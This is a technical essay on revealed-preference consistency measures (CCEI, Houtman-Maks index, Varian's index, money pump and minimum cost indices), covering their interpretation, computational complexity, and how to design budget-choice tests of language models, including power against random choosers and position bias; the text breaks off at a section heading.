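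$$\min_R \frac{\sum_{(t,s) \in R} p_t \cdot (x_t - x_s)}{\sum_t p_t \cdot x_t},$$

where the minimum is over all sets whose removal leaves no violation of GARP. Each comparison in the three-purchase cycle costs 1 to remove and one is enough, so the index is 1/45. Extra purchases can never reduce the cost of removing the violations, but they do add to total spending, so this index can improve with new contradictions too. In Kader's example, the third purchase raises the cost from 2 to 3 but spending from 20 to 35, and the index falls from 0.1 to about 0.09.

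Dean compares the last two measures on a cycle in which the chooser passes up savings of 1 dollar, 1 dollar and 10 dollars. Before we divide by spending, the minimum cost is 1 dollar, because removing one of the 1-dollar comparisons breaks the cycle, while the money pump is 12 dollars, the sum of all three. It isn't obvious which measure describes the failure better, because we can't tell from the record whether the chooser made a small mistake on a 1-dollar comparison or a larger one on the 10-dollar comparison.

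### One large mistake or many small ones

Suppose two choosers each make ten purchases, five at prices (1, 2) and five at prices (2, 1), with 10 to spend each time.

The first chooser normally buys two units of the second good and spends the rest on the first good. These purchases are (6, 2) at the first prices and (4, 2) at the second, which are consistent. Once, however, the chooser buys (2, 4) at the first prices. This purchase conflicts with every purchase of (4, 2), because (4, 2) would have cost 2 less at the first prices and (2, 4) would have cost 2 less at the second.

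The second chooser buys (3, 3.5) every time at the first prices and (3.5, 3) every time at the second. Each purchase at one set of prices conflicts with all five at the other, but buying the other bundle would save only 0.5 each time.

| Measure | Perfect score | One large mistake | Many small mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman-Maks index | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| CCEI | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Varian's index (sum of squares) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0125 |
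| Money pump index (worst cycle) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Minimum cost index | 0 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

The first chooser is much more consistent by the Houtman-Maks index, but the second is by the CCEI. The first is slightly more consistent by the minimum cost index. The second is more consistent by Varian's index, but only because that index squares the reductions. Without squaring, the reductions total 0.2 for the first chooser and 0.25 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

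I don't think any of these rankings is simply the right one.

 

A researcher who wants to know how often a model departs from a stable rule would use the Houtman-Maks index, while one worried about costly errors would use the CCEI. In practice, the measures disagree less than this example suggests. Dean and Martin compared several of them on the grocery purchases of 977 households, and the lowest rank correlation was 0.80, between the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index.

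### Does a CCEI of 0.8 mean that the chooser wastes 20%?

Many papers describe a chooser with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. Varian similarly wrote that the index allows a consumer to "waste" a fraction of income at each observation. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) disputes this reading. Money is wasted only if the chooser could have achieved the same result for less. That result can't be the utility they were maximizing, because no utility function fits their choices.

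Perhaps the chooser could have bought the same bundles for less. Echenique tests this idea on a two-purchase example, which I scale up by ten.

The chooser spends 10 on (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1), and 10 on (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The first bundle would have cost 8 at the second prices, and the second would have cost 5 at the first prices, so the CCEI is 0.8. But buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35%.

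Polisson and Quah give the index a more exact meaning by asking whether each bundle was the cheapest way for the chooser to reach the utility it gave them. If the CCEI is 0.9, then under some well-behaved utility function, the chooser could never have saved materially more than 10% on any purchase without losing utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, they could have saved 10%, or as close to it as we like, on at least one purchase.

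Echenique accepts this account and recommends its wording to researchers, but he denies that it justifies the usual talk of waste. The CCEI bounds the loss on the worst purchase and does not measure the average loss. The chooser who made one large mistake has a CCEI of 0.8, although a single utility function perfectly explains nine of their ten purchases. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index.

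Echenique also objects to using the CCEI to rank people. He imagines two choosers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. With one set they spend 10% of their budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and with the other they do the reverse. Alice uses the same tastes in nine rounds out of ten, while Bob switches every round. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, but Alice's Houtman-Maks index is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5.

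In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the CCEI rises as the two sets of tastes move further apart, so the less stable chooser gets the better score. He notes that this problem also affects Varian's index and the money pump index. A clearer definition of the CCEI doesn't answer this objection, which is about whether the index tracks how unstable someone's preferences are. In their reading of the CCEI, Polisson and Quah don't claim that it tracks this instability.

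### Exact ties and sudden jumps

A record can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose a chooser with 12 to spend buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1), when (0, 6) would have cost only 6. Later, at prices (1, 2), they buy (0, 6), when (4, 4) would also have cost 12. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (4, 4), and the second reveals that (0, 6) is at least as good, so the record violates GARP. But at any efficiency level below 1, the violation disappears because (4, 4) no longer counts as affordable in the second purchase.

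Varian's index and the minimum cost index also give this record a perfect score of 0, because removing a tie adds nothing to either index. The Houtman-Maks index is 1/2 and the money pump index is 1/4, so both detect the failure. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) reports that, for many standard indices, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a well-behaved utility function fits the data.

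Andrews proves that an experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random. Each question's prices must be drawn from a continuous distribution, independently of the other questions' prices. The budget must be fixed or drawn independently of the prices, and the chooser must spend all of it. Each choice must also depend only on the prices and budget in its own question. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the CCEI equals 1 if and only if the record satisfies GARP.

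To see why, take a bundle from one question and the budget from another. With two goods, the prices at which the bundle costs exactly that budget form a straight line in a graph of all possible prices. Prices drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on that line. Because there are only finitely many pairs of questions, the probability of any such tie is also zero. Without ties, the bundle not chosen in each comparison of a forbidden cycle costs strictly less than the budget, so breaking the cycle requires an efficiency level below 1.

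An experimenter can easily break these conditions by accident. Rounding prices to whole numbers makes ties possible again. If a language model can see earlier questions while answering a new one, its choice may also depend on the prices in those questions.

The money pump indices detect every failure even when there are ties, but they can jump when a choice barely changes. Suppose the chooser in the example above had first bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4). That bundle would have cost 12.03 at the later prices, which is over budget, so the record would satisfy GARP and the money pump index would be 0. If the first purchase had been (4.01, 3.98), it would have cost 11.97 at the later prices, so the record would violate GARP and the index would be about 0.25. The CCEI would fall only from 1 to 0.9975 between these two cases.

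Andrews prefers the CCEI for this reason, since he wants a measure that could also serve as a penalty in training. But the jump isn't necessarily a fault in a measure meant only for evaluation, because the chooser who bought (4.01, 3.98) did pass up a bundle that cost half as much and that they later chose over (4.01, 3.98).

### What counts as a good score

Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to consistent. Varian suggested this threshold "perhaps for sentimental reasons", because 5% is the customary cut-off in significance tests. However, a CCEI of 0.95 describes the size of the savings in a cycle and doesn't limit how often a test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis, as a 5% significance level does. The three-purchase cycle has a CCEI of 0.93, so it fails by this convention, but it would pass if each alternative had cost 14.5 instead of 14.

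The same inconsistency can also produce very different scores, depending on the prices. Echenique describes a chooser who spends 98% of the budget on the second good in one round and 98% on the third good in the next. With one pair of price lists, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first good, rather than the second, is the cheap one in the second list, the chooser doesn't violate GARP.

The units matter too. In *Measuring Rationality*, Allen and Rehbeck (2019) found that the correlation between a measure of consistency and a variable such as education or income can change sign when researchers measure errors in dollars instead of percentages, although this happened less with experimental data.

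A score that looks excellent may be easy to get by choosing at random. In Dean and Martin's grocery data, removing comparisons worth an average of 0.16% of a household's spending was enough to eliminate its violations. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets averaged only 0.45%. The real households were more consistent than chance, but by much less than a reader would expect from the 0.16% figure alone.

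Echenique recommends reporting several measures, along with the strengths and weaknesses of each. For a language model, a low CCEI with a high Houtman-Maks index would point to a few bad answers that a researcher could go back and read, while the reverse pattern would point to small inconsistencies spread across many answers.

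## Which of these measures can be computed quickly, and which cannot?

The CCEI is quick to compute because it shrinks every budget by the same fraction. Lowering the efficiency level can only remove comparisons, so a record that satisfies GARP at one level satisfies it at every lower level. A program can start at 0.5, move up to 0.75 if the record passes or down to 0.25 if it fails, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten checks locate the CCEI to within 0.001. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, traces this method to Varian.

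A few more checks give the exact CCEI. A comparison drops out when the efficiency level falls below the alternative's cost divided by what the chooser spent, so the CCEI must be 1 or one of these ratios. For 100 observations there are at most 9,900 ratios, and a program that sorts them and checks levels in between can find the right one in about 14 checks. For 5,000 observations there are almost 25 million ratios, and 25 checks are enough.

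Cherchye and colleagues give an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $n^{2.376} \log n$. The exponent comes from a fast matrix multiplication method that can also find the chains of revealed preferences. Replacing this method with the quadratic GARP check by Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduces the growth to $n^2 \log n$.

### Finding the fewest purchases to discard

The Houtman-Maks index is harder to compute because it requires choosing which purchases to discard. If purchases are points and revealed preferences are arrows, as in the faster GARP check, the task is to remove as few points as possible so that no violating cycle remains. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, leave out exact ties, so every cycle of arrows is a violation. The task is then a case of the directed feedback vertex set problem.

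Discarding the purchase with the most conflicts first doesn't always minimize the number of discards. Suppose purchase 1 conflicts with purchases 2, 3 and 4, and that 2 also conflicts with 5, 3 with 6, and 4 with 7. Purchase 1 has the most conflicts, but discarding it leaves three separate conflicts, which take three more discards, so only three of the seven purchases are kept. Discarding 2, 3 and 4 instead removes every conflict and keeps four purchases, so the index is 4/7 rather than 3/7.

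Cherchye and colleagues show that a fast algorithm is unlikely by starting from the independent set problem, which is already known to be NP-hard. One example of this problem is choosing the largest possible group of party guests in which no two have quarrelled. We can turn the guest list into a record of purchases by assigning each guest one good and one observation. In the observation for a guest named Ann, the chooser buys one unit of Ann's good at a price of 1. The goods of people she has quarrelled with cost almost nothing, and everyone else's cost 2.

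In this construction, if Ann and Bob have quarrelled, each one's purchase is revealed preferred to the other's, so the two purchases conflict. Otherwise, neither purchase is revealed preferred to the other. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest group of guests in which no two have quarrelled, so a fast way to compute the index would also be a fast way to find that group for any guest list.

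The yes-or-no version of the problem is whether discarding at most $k$ purchases leaves a set that satisfies GARP. This is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because we can quickly verify any proposed solution by checking the remaining purchases against GARP.

Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. Cherchye and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can always find a consistent set that is at least some fixed fraction of the largest one, however small the fraction. (Like the other limits here, this assumes that P is not equal to NP, or in other words that not every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method.)

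The prospects are somewhat better for approximating the number of discards. Boodaghians and Vetta cite an algorithm by Paul Seymour that exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most about $\log n \log \log n$, up to a constant. They also report that, when there are many goods, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of 1.36. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no constant factor is possible at all. (This is an unproven but widely used assumption about which problems are hard to approximate.)

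Such a guarantee is more useful when most of the purchases are consistent. Suppose a method never discards more than twice as many purchases as necessary. If 990 out of 1,000 purchases are consistent, it keeps at least 980, which is close to the right answer. If only 400 are consistent, it could discard everything and still meet the guarantee.

### Two goods or three

The guest-list example needs as many goods as guests. With only a few goods, some patterns of arrows can't occur, which might make the problem easier. Boodaghians and Vetta showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time with two goods but is NP-complete with three.

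With two goods, every violating cycle contains two purchases that conflict directly, so discarding one purchase from each conflicting pair removes every violation. If we draw a line between every two purchases that conflict, the task is to find the smallest set of purchases that includes at least one end of every line. This is known as the vertex cover problem. In the earlier example of many small mistakes, all five purchases at one set of prices cover every line and no smaller set does, which is why the Houtman-Maks index was 0.5.

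Vertex cover is NP-hard for arbitrary graphs. But Boodaghians and Vetta prove that conflicts over two goods always form a perfect graph, and Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver found a polynomial-time method for solving vertex cover on perfect graphs in the 1980s. A graph is perfect if it has no odd holes and no odd antiholes, by a theorem from 2006. An odd hole is a ring of an odd number of points, at least five, with lines only between neighbours on the ring. In an odd antihole, each point has a line to every other point except its two neighbours on the ring.

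To rule out odd holes, we arrange the bundles from left to right by how much of the first good they contain. If a bundle conflicts with one bundle on its left and another on its right, those two also conflict with each other, for much the same geometric reason that longer cycles were ruled out with two goods. In a hole, a bundle's two neighbours never conflict with each other, so they must both be on the same side of it. If both are on its right, then each of them has a neighbour on its left, and therefore has both neighbours on its left. Bundles with both neighbours on the right must therefore alternate around the hole with bundles that have both on the left, which is impossible if the number of bundles is odd.

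An antihole with five points is also a hole, so the same argument covers it. In a larger antihole, similar reasoning shows that all the bundles a given bundle conflicts with lie on one side of it. But such an antihole always contains three bundles that all conflict with each other, and the middle one has a conflict on each side, which is a contradiction.

The Houtman-Maks index is therefore fast to compute for the two-good budget problems that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5. If a researcher adds a third good to look for longer cycles, fast computation is no longer guaranteed.

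The proof for three goods uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether one can set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Boodaghians and Vetta use planar 3-SAT, in which one can draw the links between variables and conditions without any crossing.

Each variable becomes a ring with an even number of purchases, in which every purchase conflicts with its two neighbours. Removing these conflicts with the fewest discards means discarding every second purchase, and the two ways to do this represent true and false. Each condition becomes three purchases that all conflict with each other, so at least two of them must be discarded. Each of the three also conflicts with one purchase on a variable's ring, so it can stay only if that purchase is discarded, which happens when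 the variable has the value the condition calls for. Discarding just half of each ring and two purchases per condition therefore removes every conflict only if some assignment meets every condition.

The last step is to show that purchases of three goods can produce this pattern. Each bundle is a point in three-dimensional space, and each budget is the region on or below a plane. Boodaghians and Vetta place all the bundles close together on the underside of a sphere. A plane cuts a sphere in a circle, so the affordable bundles at each observation lie inside a circular patch, with the chosen bundle on its edge. Changing the prices changes the size and direction of the patch. Purchases of three goods can therefore produce any pattern of arrows that overlapping discs on a flat page can produce. The rings and triangles can be built from such discs.

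### Varian's index and the minimum cost index

The guest list example also shows that computing Varian's index is NP-hard. The goods of people who have quarrelled cost almost nothing, so breaking a conflict means cutting one purchase's efficiency level from 1 to almost 0, which amounts to discarding that purchase. Cherchye and colleagues prove the result for the sum of the reductions and for the sum of their squares or other fixed powers.

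As the power increases, the largest reduction makes up more of the total. In the limit only the largest reduction counts, so lowering all the levels together does no worse, and the result is the CCEI. Varian's index is therefore hard to compute because it requires choosing which levels to lower. Cherchye and colleagues find that under other axioms, including WARP and SARP, a single common level is still easy to compute, while choosing separate levels or which observations to discard is still hard.

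The minimum cost index removes arrows rather than points. Finding the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every cycle is the feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp showed to be NP-hard in 1972. A construction by Rahul Deb and Mallesh Pai, which Boodaghians and Vetta reproduce, turns any pattern of arrows into a record of purchases, provided there are as many goods as observations.

In each observation, one good has a price of 1 and the others are free (very low prices would also work). The chooser buys one unit of the priced good. Every other bundle contains none of that good if there should be an arrow to it, and two units if there should not. Each arrow then represents a saving of 1, so the cheapest way to remove the violations is to remove the fewest arrows. Computing the minimum cost index must therefore be NP-hard as well.

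### Averaging over cycles

Summarizing the money pump index is hard because there can be far too many violating cycles to list. With 25 observations, Kader counts more than a trillion possible cycles of exactly ten purchases. Echenique and colleagues, quoted in Smeulders's *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (2015), checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases because there were too many to check them all. Smeulders and co-authors proved in 2013 that the exact mean and median of the index over all violating cycles are NP-hard to compute.

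The largest and smallest values are easier to compute, and Smeulders and co-authors adapted an algorithm by Karp to find them. A simpler method can find the largest value without listing the cycles. To check whether any cycle has a value above 0.1, for each arrow one subtracts a tenth of what the chooser spent from the saving. A cycle has a value above 0.1 if its adjusted savings add up to more than zero, and standard shortest-path methods can find such a cycle quickly. Repeating the check with other thresholds narrows the range containing the largest value.

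Kader proposes estimating the mean from random samples. The program puts the observations in a random order, then makes a cycle from every run of two or more consecutive observations by joining the end back to the start. It also adds every pair that isn't already included. This gives $(n-1)^2$ cycles, and the program can find the violations among them and calculate their values in time proportional to $n^2$. It then repeats the process with new random orders.

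Every cycle of two purchases appears in every random order, but a longer cycle appears only if its purchases are next to each other in the right order. Kader corrects for this by giving rarer cycles more weight. As the number of random orders grows, the estimate converges on the true mean. A similar calculation gives the median.

Kader tried this on the grocery purchases of 396 households that violated GARP. Most needed about 1,200 random orders, and the calculation took seconds. The estimated mean was 0.0607 on average, compared with 0.0610 when counting only cycles of up to four purchases. For 75 of the households, the largest and smallest values were the same, so the exact mean was known, and the estimates matched it. This match is weak evidence, though, because any weighted average will be right if every cycle has the same value.

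The sampling estimate may agree closely with the short-cycle figure partly because both methods leave out the same cycles. With 26 observations per household, any particular cycle of five purchases appears in about one random order in 72,000, so a sample of 1,200 orders will miss most such cycles. Kader acknowledges that if violations occurred only in very long cycles, an accurate estimate could take an impossibly large sample, but expects short cycles to be common in consumer data. Nobody has shown that short cycles are also common in language models' choices.

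### Hard problems on small and large datasets

Real records may be much easier than the worst cases, and integer programming can take advantage of this. It is a method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For the Houtman-Maks index, let $z_t$ be 1 if we keep observation $t$ and 0 if we discard it. Also give each observation a utility $u_t$ between 0 and 1. The program makes the sum of the $z_t$ as large as possible while requiring

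$$u_t \ge u_s + \tfrac{1}{n} - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)(1 - z_t)$$

whenever $x_t$ is strictly revealed preferred to $x_s$. If we keep observation $t$, then $u_t$ must be at least $1/n$ higher than $u_s$. If we discard it, the condition becomes $u_t \ge u_s - 1$, which is always true. For an exact tie, put 0 in place of both $1/n$ terms.

A typical solver first lets the $z_t$ be fractions. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and its optimal value is an upper limit on how many observations can be kept. The solver then sets one of the $z_t$ to 0 and to 1 in turn, and computes a new limit for each case. It can skip any case whose limit is no better than a solution it has already found. In the worst case, the number of cases left to try still grows exponentially with the number of observations.

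Economists have written similar programs for the minimum cost index and a version of Varian's index, and Kader describes the solvers as typically very fast. On choice data from published experiments, every calculation of these indices took less than three seconds. Older methods could not always handle even experimental data. Smeulders quotes a 2014 study by Choi and colleagues that could give only upper bounds on the largest consistent set for some subjects, because the exact calculation was too demanding.

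Running times from experiments with people are a poor guide to how long the program above would take on a language model's choices. Those experiments often have 25 to 50 choices per person, and with 50 choices the program has at most 2,450 conditions. With 5,000 choices from a language model, it could have almost 25 million conditions and 5,000 yes-or-no decisions.

The time needed to compute the Houtman-Maks index depends largely on how inconsistent the model is. A purchase that isn't part of any violating cycle never has to be removed, and the program can handle each strongly connected group of purchases separately. If only 40 of a model's 5,000 answers belong to groups with violations, the index is about as hard to compute as for a person who made 40 choices. If the model chooses almost at random, nearly all its answers may belong to one large group. Researchers often compare a chooser's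 score with the scores of simulated random choosers, and computing those could take longer than computing the model's own score.

When an exact answer takes too long, a researcher can still find a range for the index. Any consistent set of purchases gives a lower limit. If a program finds 100 conflicting pairs that have no purchase in common, at least 100 purchases must be removed, which gives an upper limit. If the ranges for two models don't overlap, the researcher knows which model scores higher.

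### Testing more specific hypotheses

Testing for a particular kind of utility function can be much harder than checking GARP, or only slightly harder, depending on the kind.

Expected utility with a concave utility function is one of the easier cases. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a test for it that works on a finite record of choices, and Andrews proposes using the test on language models. The chooser divides a budget between securities, each of which pays out in one state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. The hypothesis is that the chooser assigns a probability $\mu_s$ to each state $s$, has one concave utility function $u$ for money, and maximizes expected utility.

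The difficulty is that the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown utilities, which a linear program can't handle directly. Logarithms solve this. Suppose the chooser buys some of every security. At the best choice, an extra unit of money must be worth the same whichever security the chooser spends it on. If $u$ is smooth, this means

$$\mu_s \, u'(x_{t,s}) = \lambda_t \, p_{t,s}.$$

Here $x_{t,s}$ is the payoff the chooser bought for state $s$ in problem $t$, and $p_{t,s}$ is its price per unit. The term $u'$ is the extra utility from a little more money in that state, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility of an extra unit of budget. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Concavity requires that $u'$ be no higher at a larger payoff than at a smaller one, which is also a linear condition on the logarithms.

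With 100 problems and three states, this linear program has about 400 unknowns. The linear program for the Afriat inequalities would have 200, because it has two unknowns per observation (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). Andrews also defines a graded version, modelled on the CCEI. A binary search can compute it by solving a linear program at each step.

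Requiring concave utility makes this test stricter, whereas it adds no restriction in Afriat's theorem. Concavity means that the chooser never prefers a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain, so someone who enjoys risk could maximize expected utility and still fail the test.

Testing for separable preferences, such as a ranking of food baskets that never depends on what else the chooser buys, is much harder. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for Separability Is Hard*, points out that any study limited to supermarket purchases relies on separability. An experiment that gives a language model a separate grocery budget also relies on it if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the model's choices in general.

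Echenique proves that the test is NP-complete, again using 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a pair of baskets that the purchases alone don't rank. Ranking the pair one way represents true and the other way false. Separability requires the ranking to stay the same wherever the pair appears, just as a variable must have the same value in every condition. Each condition becomes a set of purchases that closes a cycle only if all three of its pairs are ranked the wrong way. Separable preferences can therefore explain the record only if some assignment meets every condition.

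The proof requires only nine goods. An earlier proof, in Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock's *Revealed Preference tests for Weak Separability* (2011), required the number of goods to grow with the data. That paper also developed an integer programming method for the test. Crama, Demuynck and colleagues use integer programming to test whether a household with two decision makers could have made a set of choices, and they show that this problem is NP-complete too.

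Some questions don't fit the assumption that more is better. A person who favours a tax rate of 30% may like both 20% and 40% less. Avner Seror developed a test for choosers with such an ideal point, who answer the same survey several times under different budget constraints. A researcher who knew the ideal point could reverse the direction of each budget that had the ideal point on its cheaper side, then run an ordinary GARP check. But the ideal point is unknown, and with $n$ rounds there are $2^n$ possible combinations of reversals.

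*A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) shows that very few of these combinations matter. Whether to reverse a round's budget depends only on the first question where the ideal point differs from that round's answer. Sorting the answers into a tree, one question at a time, shows that a survey with $m$ questions and $n$ rounds has at most $2(m+1)n$ relevant combinations. Ideal points that coincide with an answer add at most $n$ more checks. For 10 questions and 50 rounds, the test needs at most 1,150 GARP checks instead of more than a quadrillion.

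Finding the largest part of the survey that fits an ideal point is still NP-hard. He and Hu show this by converting any record of $T$ purchases into $T$ survey rounds with the same comparisons, then adding $T+1$ identical rounds. Because the added rounds outnumber the others, the largest consistent set must include them. These added rounds restrict the ideal point to positions where no budget from the original purchases needs reversing. The number of other rounds in the set is then the answer to the original Houtman-Maks problem.

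The table lists the problems in this section, along with the basic GARP check.

| Problem | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GARP | Polynomial, about $n^2$ | Talla Nobibon and colleagues |
| CCEI | Polynomial | Cherchye and colleagues |
| Houtman-Maks index, two goods | Polynomial | Boodaghians and Vetta |
| Houtman-Maks index, three or more goods | NP-complete | Boodaghians and Vetta |
| Varian's index | NP-hard | Cherchye and colleagues |
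| Minimum cost index | NP-hard | Follows from Deb and Pai's construction |
| Money pump index, largest and smallest value | Polynomial | Smeulders and co-authors, cited by Kader |
| Money pump index, mean and median | NP-hard, but sampling gives estimates | Smeulders and co-authors; Kader |
| Expected utility with concave utility | Polynomial (linear program) | Echenique and Saito, cited by Andrews |
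| Separable preferences | NP-complete, even with nine goods | Echenique |
| Household of two decision makers | NP-complete | Crama and colleagues |
| Preferences with an ideal point | Polynomial | He and Hu |
| Houtman-Maks index for an ideal point | NP-hard | He and Hu |

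## What must a test on a language model control for?

A passing score is weak evidence of consistency if a chooser picking at random would probably have passed too. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a specified kind of inconsistent chooser, usually a random one. A researcher can calculate power before testing a model, because it depends only on the budgets and the kind of chooser specified.

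### How often would a random chooser pass?

Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend on two goods at prices (1, 2), and another 10 at prices (2, 1). Each time, it splits the money between the goods at random, with every split equally likely. Its first bundle is affordable at the second prices only if it spent at most a third of the money on the first good, which doubles in price. Its second bundle is affordable at the first prices only if it spent at most a third on the second good. The purchases violate GARP only if both of these things happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the chooser passes eight times out of nine even though it has no preferences.

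More purchases make the test harder to pass by luck. If a random chooser makes five purchases at each set of prices, it fails about 75% of the time, because it needs only one purchase at each set of prices to fall in the third of the budget line that it could also afford at the other prices.

For realistic sets of budgets, simulation is easier than algebra. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of using random choosers to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure a test's power. His method simulates many random choosers on the experiment's budgets and counts how many violate GARP. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, simulated random choosers for an experiment in which supermarket customers each solved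 22 budget problems. Only 1.5% of the simulated choosers had a CCEI above 0.9, whereas the customers averaged 0.941.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success is the share of real choosers that pass minus the share of random choosers that pass. If a model passed the two-purchase test in every session, its predictive success would be 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. On a ten-purchase test, it would be about 0.75.

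Allowing for small errors reduces a test's power to detect random choices. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which tested whether people consider related decisions one at a time or together, calculated how often random choices would pass each of its tests. They would pass one test 9% of the time with no errors allowed and 41% of the time with two.

Power also depends on how the budgets cross. If the chooser had 30 to spend at the second prices, it could afford everything on the first budget line, and nothing it bought on the second line would have been affordable on the first, so no pair of purchases could conflict. With prices closer together, at (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) with 10 to spend each time, the random chooser violates GARP 23% of the time, twice as often as before. But these violations are mild, since the other bundle is never more than 9% cheaper. If a researcher accepts any CCEI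 of 0.95 or more, the random chooser fails only about 5% of the time with the close prices, compared with 9% for the original ones. The best budgets for an exact GARP test are therefore not always the best for a test with a CCEI threshold.

### More goods can weaken the test

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, by Ian Crawford and Longye Tian, proves that adding goods eventually leaves a test with almost no power to detect inconsistency. For any fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that price differences between goods don't fade away. A test still needs more than two goods to reveal a cycle of three purchases in which no two directly conflict.

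Extending the two-purchase example from two goods to 20 cuts the chance that random choices produce a violation from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 240. Suppose ten goods are priced at 1 and ten at 2, and the two groups then swap prices. A violation requires each purchase to be affordable at the other's prices, which happens only if at least two thirds of the money in each went on the ten goods that were expensive at the time. With two goods, a third of random splits meet that threshold. With 20, a random split usually spreads the money fairly evenly between the groups, so only about 6% do.

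Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with prices as widely spread as in American grocery data. With ten purchases, random choosers passed more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases, it took 20 goods for them to pass 95% of the time. A language model can answer far more than 50 questions, so tests with several goods may still work, but the researcher has to increase the number of questions along with the number of goods. Budgets that cross more often also make the test harder to pass at random. One price-drawing rule common in experiments discards budgets that are small for both goods. With 25 purchases and 20 goods, this rule cut the random choosers' pass rate to 60%.

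These figures apply to a chooser that is equally likely to pick any split. A chooser that spends everything on one randomly picked good violates GARP in the 20-good example whenever it picks an expensive good both times, which happens with probability 1 in 4, the same as with two goods. No GARP test has any power against the half-and-half program from the introduction, because that program always passes. A statement of power is therefore incomplete unless it describes the chooser the test is meant to detect.

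The chooser's own answers, shuffled, are a more realistic benchmark than uniformly random choices. A permutation test proposed in 2023 by Laurens Cherchye and co-authors keeps the budgets fixed and shuffles the spending shares between them thousands of times, recalculating the CCEI each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled records score higher than the real one, the chooser counts as an approximate utility maximizer. This shows whether the chooser responds to prices consistently. The test can't assess a model that always divides its money in the same proportions, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing.

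### Prices, wording and options

Drawing prices at random avoids the exact ties discussed earlier, but if each model gets its own draw, one may face budgets that cross more often and fail more for that reason alone. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* gave all its participants the same budgets to keep the test's power equal. A researcher comparing models can avoid ties and keep power equal by drawing one set of prices at random and using it for every model. Choosing each new budget in response to the last answer is riskier because it can make the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian simulated a design in which the previous bundle is always exactly affordable. With ten goods, random choosers passed it 97% of the time, compared with 77% when prices were drawn independently.

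The wording of prices can cause consistency failures. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* used two versions, one stating how many units a point buys and the other how many points a unit costs. In the first version, a higher number means a cheaper good. A model that wants as many items as possible but always mistakes this number for a price would spend everything on the more expensive good, buying (0, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 0) at prices (2, 1). Its CCEI would be 0.5, even though its preferences and its mistake stayed the same. To guard against misunderstanding, the GPT-3.5 experiment asked three comprehension questions 25 times each, and the model always answered correctly. Such questions don't guarantee that a model reads every later price correctly.

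Many experiments replace the budget line with a list of options, which slightly changes the test's power. In the two-purchase example, if the random chooser picks from eleven evenly spaced splits on each line, four of them lie in the overlapping part, and the chance of a violation rises from 11% to 13%. Researchers comparing the two formats should account for this before attributing a change in score to the model.

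A test must also control for the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the top option. If every list runs from spending everything on the first good to spending everything on the second, the model will buy only the first good and pass perfectly, just as someone who wanted nothing else would. If the researcher shuffles the lists, the same habit will produce random purchases and many violations, so it will look like incoherent preferences.

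This is a real problem with language models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and found that several were strongly biased towards one position. They randomized the order and estimated the bias separately, using a model in which the probability of choosing option A over option B, when A comes first, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \alpha)}}.$$

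Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ measure how attractive the options are, and $\alpha$ is the advantage of coming first. Because this formula gives every option a fixed score, it produces a ranking even when the choices form cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues therefore measured coherence separately, as the probability that three options chosen at random form a cycle.

A model's choices in a test may have no consequences. A model that divides 100 points between meat and tomatoes gets neither, so its answer may be closer to a statement about preferences than to a choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* addressed this by making the model carry out the task it picked. Budget experiments usually have no comparable consequence. Some mention a payment rule in the prompt, but the payment is imaginary.

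A test that uses only one wording can't show whether a model's preferences change with the wording. To check this, a researcher can ask about the same budgets in several wordings, then test the answers to each wording separately and all the answers together. If the model passes each separate test but fails the combined one, its ranking of the options is stable within each wording but changes between wordings.

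### One conversation or many

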